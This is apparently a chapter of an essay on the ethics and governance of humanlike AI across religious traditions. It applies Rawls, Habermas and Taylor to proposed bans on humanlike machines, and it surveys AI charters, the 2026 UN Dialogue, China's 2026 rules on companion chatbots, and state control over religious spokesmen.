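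The test supports the ban only to the extent that the public reason justifies it. If every AI system had to carry insurance, victims might collect from the machine as easily as from a company. The forum post also points out that a company is a kind of artificial agent, and objects that the draft would stop people from creating a legal entity run entirely by software. One answer is that a court can jail a company's directors.

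The claim that legal personality for machines lowers the standing of human beings does worse on Rawls's test. Indian courts treat Hindu deities as legal persons that own temple land through human managers, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. It would be hard to show that either practice has lowered any human being's standing.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Rawls asked too much of believers, many of whom can't separate their religious reasons from their public ones. In his view, they may speak in wholly religious terms in newspapers, meetings and campaigns. But somebody has to translate their reasons into generally accessible language before parliaments, courts and ministries act on them, and secular citizens should help. An imam could tell a public meeting that only a *mukallaf* can be liable for harm, and a ministry could then draft a law that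 always places liability on a human being or a company.

That translation loses little, because the doctrine was always about liability. The hadiths on image-making are much harder to translate. A civil servant might turn "imitates God's creation" into "may deceive people about what it is". That rule would be sensible, but it would address deception instead of imitation. It would cover text chatbots, to which Kharif's argument does not apply, and permit a clearly labelled robot hostess, which Kharif would forbid.

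The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in the 1990s that traditions could agree on norms while keeping their own reasons for them. One of his examples was a group of Thai Buddhist reformers who supported democracy and human rights out of a commitment to non-violence. With this approach, nobody has to translate their reasons. A Muslim can back the ban because no machine is a *mukallaf*, a Catholic because it keeps human responsibility in view, and Naidoo because chatbots can't be accountable to anyone. Lewis and his co-authors might still prefer each community to decide what standing to give its machines.

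Such an agreement may be fragile, because people who accept a rule for different reasons can easily disagree about its exceptions. If a machine turned out to feel pain, many Buddhists would probably want the law to protect it, perhaps by letting a guardian sue on its behalf. A Muslim who had supported the ban out of concern for accountability might see no reason to change it.

Taylor's approach seems the best way to get governments to sign a treaty, since they can't wait until the whole world shares a philosophy. Rawls's test is better for deciding when a state may punish someone. A Japanese engineer fined for breaking the ban, for example, deserves a reason that doesn't depend on scripture they don't accept.

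### Culture as an excuse

Governments can misuse respect for different traditions, as Pak-Hang Wong, who thinks robots might achieve personhood on Confucian terms, warned in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). Officials can excuse abuses by claiming that their culture lacks a value such as privacy, or holds a conflicting one, such as a belief in state intervention. For example, a ministry could put cameras in every companion robot and justify the surveillance as a way to promote family harmony. Wong didn't think citing human rights ended the argument, because defenders of rights had not dealt properly with cultural difference.

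It matters whom a measure restricts. Kharif's ruling restricts people who make robots, whereas a government that reads a widow's conversations with her chatbot for the sake of her dignity restricts the person it says it is protecting. It also matters whether people within the culture can disagree in public without being punished.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, including Yi Zeng in Beijing, were more hopeful in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that misunderstanding and mistrust between East Asia and the West often hinder cooperation more than real disagreements about values do, and that countries can agree on practical matters without agreeing on principles. For example, two governments could exchange reports of AI accidents even if only one thinks dignity comes from God.

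Their argument is persuasive for dangers that everyone recognises. It is less helpful for humanlike machines, because whether there is a problem at all depends on people's principles. Engineers in Riyadh and Osaka can agree on how quickly a robot's arm must stop when it touches a child, but that doesn't settle whether the robot may have a face.

### Charters and declarations

Governments, religious leaders and scientists have signed many texts on AI. None of those in the table binds a government, and few deal with humanlike machines.

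| Text | Who wrote it | What it contains on humanlike machines |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | An expert group, then government negotiators | Disclosure, a right to refuse, and caution about treating machines as people |
| Riyadh Charter (2024) | An Islamic intergovernmental body and the Saudi data authority | Nothing in its main principles |
| Rome Call (2020) | The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life | Nothing in its six principles |
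| Summary of the UN Dialogue (2026) | The meeting's co-chairs | Nothing in its four areas of agreement |
| New York interfaith declaration (2026) | More than 200 religious representatives | A general clause on human connection |
| Rome Declaration (2026) | An assembly of Nobel laureates and others | A general call to base AI on human dignity |

According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), UNESCO's Director-General appointed the expert group in March 2020, and its members wrote their first version online within weeks. Government negotiators then revised it, and 193 states adopted the result in November 2021. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. Inter Press Service reported that states apply the text on a "voluntary" basis.

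In the final text, UNESCO asks governments to ensure that people can tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system imitating one, and that they can refuse the AI system and ask for a human. It also asks governments to raise awareness of the tendency to treat machines as people, especially where children are involved. The option to refuse comes close to Yaqub Chaudhary's demand that Muslims be free to refuse AI. But UNESCO's concern is that human likeness could deceive or influence people, so a robot with a humanlike face would be acceptable if it were labelled as a machine.

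If any AI governance text reflects Islamic objections, it should be the Riyadh Charter. ICESCO, an organisation of Muslim-majority states for education, science and culture, began with an outline for a charter on AI and the metaverse, which its council considered in December 2022 (ICESCO, *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter*, 2024). It launched the finished charter with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) in September 2024. Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* reported in March 2025 that all 53 member states had approved it at a council meeting in Tunisia. The charter still had to be put into practice, and ICESCO and SDAIA signed a further agreement to do so in December 2025 (ICESCO, 2025).

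ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) says in its abstract that existing charters do not fully reflect Islamic values. Yet its principles, as listed in MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Move to Activate Riyadh Charter on AI*, include fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability. These closely match the principles SDAIA had already published for Saudi Arabia, and most of them could appear in a European document. AbuTaleb and colleagues also care about accountability, but none of these principles would give Kharif grounds to object to a robot's face.

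Religious leaders have also signed texts that others wrote. The Pontifical Academy for Life led the Rome Call, whose six principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. IBM and Microsoft signed it in 2020. Representatives of the other Abrahamic faiths endorsed it later, and a group representing Eastern religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024, according to Richardson. Taylor would see nothing wrong with Buddhists backing a Catholic text for Buddhist reasons. But the six principles don't include Hershock's concern for freedom of attention, and signatories who joined four years after the drafting had little chance to add it.

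### Geneva, New York and Rome

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, said it gave "every country a seat at the table" (ITU (2026)). More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs reported agreement that AI has promise and risks, that poorer countries need computing power and skills, that governments must protect human rights and especially children, and that no country can govern AI alone (UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

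EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, which may surprise a reader of the jurists and philosophers. Neither did the statements of Turkey and Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. The common theme was access to AI, a concern that DeLashmutt's colleagues in Kenya and Chennai would understand. Diplomats who ask for computers aren't conveying their citizens' religious objections, though they aren't denying that those objections exist.

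In *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (Richardson, 2026), an interfaith delegate describes speakers who argued that only the UN has the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds. The UN has a better claim to legitimacy than the G7, a group of rich countries, because its membership is universal. But its members are states, and Sikh and Lakota critics of AI have no state of their own to represent them.

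The Abu Dhabi-based Muslim Council of Elders held a session on religion and AI in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, with Globethics, an ethics organisation. The session was part of a separate summit, AI for Good. The council's own account (Muslim Council of Elders, 2026) quotes a Vatican representative, a Hindu university leader and two people from the technology sector, but no Muslim jurist. The Vatican representative, Brian Patrick Green, warned against "ethics washing", or offering symbolic commitments in place of action. The participants then agreed on a global partnership to keep humanity at the centre of technological progress, which is the kind of symbolic commitment he warned against.

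The New York declaration came out of a gathering at Madison Square Garden in late August. According to IANS's *Faith leaders reject religion-fuelled hate* (2026), its signatories promised to insist that technology "strengthen rather than diminish dignity, truth, freedom and human connection". "Human connection" could cover Friedman's worry about robots crowding people out, but a company could also use the phrase to advertise a companion chatbot. Organisers asked each leader to take on at least one concrete initiative, so a temple or mosque could still give the phrase a specific meaning in practice.

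In July, Nobel laureates and others signed the Rome Declaration at Rome's city hall, during an assembly on AI and nuclear war (Dumont, 2026, *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio*). They called for AI to be based on human dignity, but nuclear weapons prompted the declaration, so it is unlikely to include rules about robot priests.

Such texts are worded generally partly so that people who disagree can accept them. Two hundred religious representatives could never have agreed on whether a robot may have a face, and a declaration that endorsed Kharif's position would have misrepresented al-Bur'i's. But it would be a mistake to cite these texts as evidence that anyone has dealt with the objections.

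### China's rules on humanlike services

China has gone much further, on secular grounds. Five government agencies issued interim measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures don't cover customer service or study tools.

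A provider may not design its service to replace users' social contact, or cater to them so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It must tell users they are talking to AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. It may not offer virtual relatives or partners to minors. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fines go up to only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a company to stop the service.

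China's official reasons for regulating AI companions concern dependence and loneliness. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. The concern is the same as in Friedman's crowding-out argument, but it doesn't rely on ubuntu. It also passes Rawls's test, because nobody needs a particular religion to see why it might be bad for a child to lose interest in talking to people.

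If the woman in Busan who lost her father lived in Shanghai, she could have a chatbot that wrote like him and regularly reminded her of the time, but her fifteen-year-old son could not have a virtual grandfather. The agencies don't object to such machines in principle. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures, the agencies encourage providers to expand into childcare and company for old people. A Confucian who worries about absent sons would therefore get only part of what they want, since a provider can obey every rule even if the son never visits his parents.

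The measures concern personality and speech more than bodies. The same regulator has drafted separate rules for "digital humans", virtual figures that simulate human appearance (Tang, 2026, *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*). It closed its consultation on the draft on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the draft as still under consideration. The draft applies to figures in non-physical environments, so it would not cover the physical robot that prompted Kharif's ruling.

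China's rules also illustrate Wong's warning. The article that protects users' relationships also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or involves illegal religious activity, and the state decides which religious activity is legal. A chatbot that taught an unregistered church's doctrine could break the rules for that alone. Other governments could copy the reminders and the protections for minors without the controls on belief. Chinese users may well accept all of these rules, but that would show legitimacy only in the sense of public acceptance, since people who object to the controls can't safely campaign against them.

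### Who chooses the spokesmen

Governments often choose who speaks for a religion. Turkey's Diyanet is a state directorate, and many of the country's Alevis, a large religious minority, say it doesn't represent them. The Egyptian state appoints the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, who chairs the Muslim Council of Elders. In October 2026 the council called for religious leaders to have a larger role in global policy on AI, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). If governments agreed to this, some of them would in effect be inviting their own appointees.

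The Riyadh Charter shows that the people who write a charter can also be among those who endorse it. ICESCO (2025) reports that its head, Salim AlMalik, presented the charter to the Fiqh Academy's session on AI in May 2025 and chaired the committee that drafted the session's decisions. He called the charter a moral compass. In their later abstract, ICESCO and SDAIA cite the charter's reception at that session as a sign that Islamic scholars had endorsed it. Scholars may well have approved of it, but at least some of the praise came from the head of the body that wrote it.

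The Hindu case is odder because India is officially a secular state, yet under "Hindu Concerns", Richardson's discussion paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum describes only the declaration from the Indian government's 2026 AI summit. The declaration's seven pillars include economic growth, efficiency and wider access to AI resources. None concerns a machine that speaks as Krishna, which upset several of the Bangladeshi Hindus whom Das and colleagues interviewed. The New York gathering had a political guest too, Mohan Bhagwat, who leads the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which India's ruling party grew.

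Scholars can be right even when a state is involved, and the alternatives to state representation also have faults. A self-appointed leader may represent nobody, and a company or charity that picks believers to consult has its own preferences. A state's delegate can at least make commitments on the government's behalf. But a minority that a government already ignores at home will be ignored abroad too if that government speaks for the minority's religion there.

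Open submissions help a little. The UN Dialogue received more than 150 written submissions, including one from the G20 Interfaith Forum, but organisers vetted the delegates who attended, and African representatives complained that visa refusals kept their experts away. Organisers could also publish who appointed each religious speaker. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls was willing to respect countries that aren't liberal democracies if, among other things, they consulted the groups within them and replied seriously to dissenters. The same condition would suit any government that claims to speak for Islam or Hinduism on AI. Such a government should have heard al-Bur'i as well as Kharif, and either of them should be able to contradict the ministry in public.

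The problem is worst where a state disputes who holds a religious office. China's government claims the right to approve the reincarnations of Tibetan lamas, including the next Dalai Lama. A UN panel that wanted a Tibetan Buddhist view of machine consciousness could invite the current Dalai Lama, who discussed the subject with Francisco Varela in 1987, or someone Beijing would accept. If every government had to approve the choice, the panel would probably end up with someone Beijing accepts. Whether a stream of consciousness could enter a computer doesn't depend on who appointed the speaker, so the panel would do better to ask scholars to explain their arguments under their own names.
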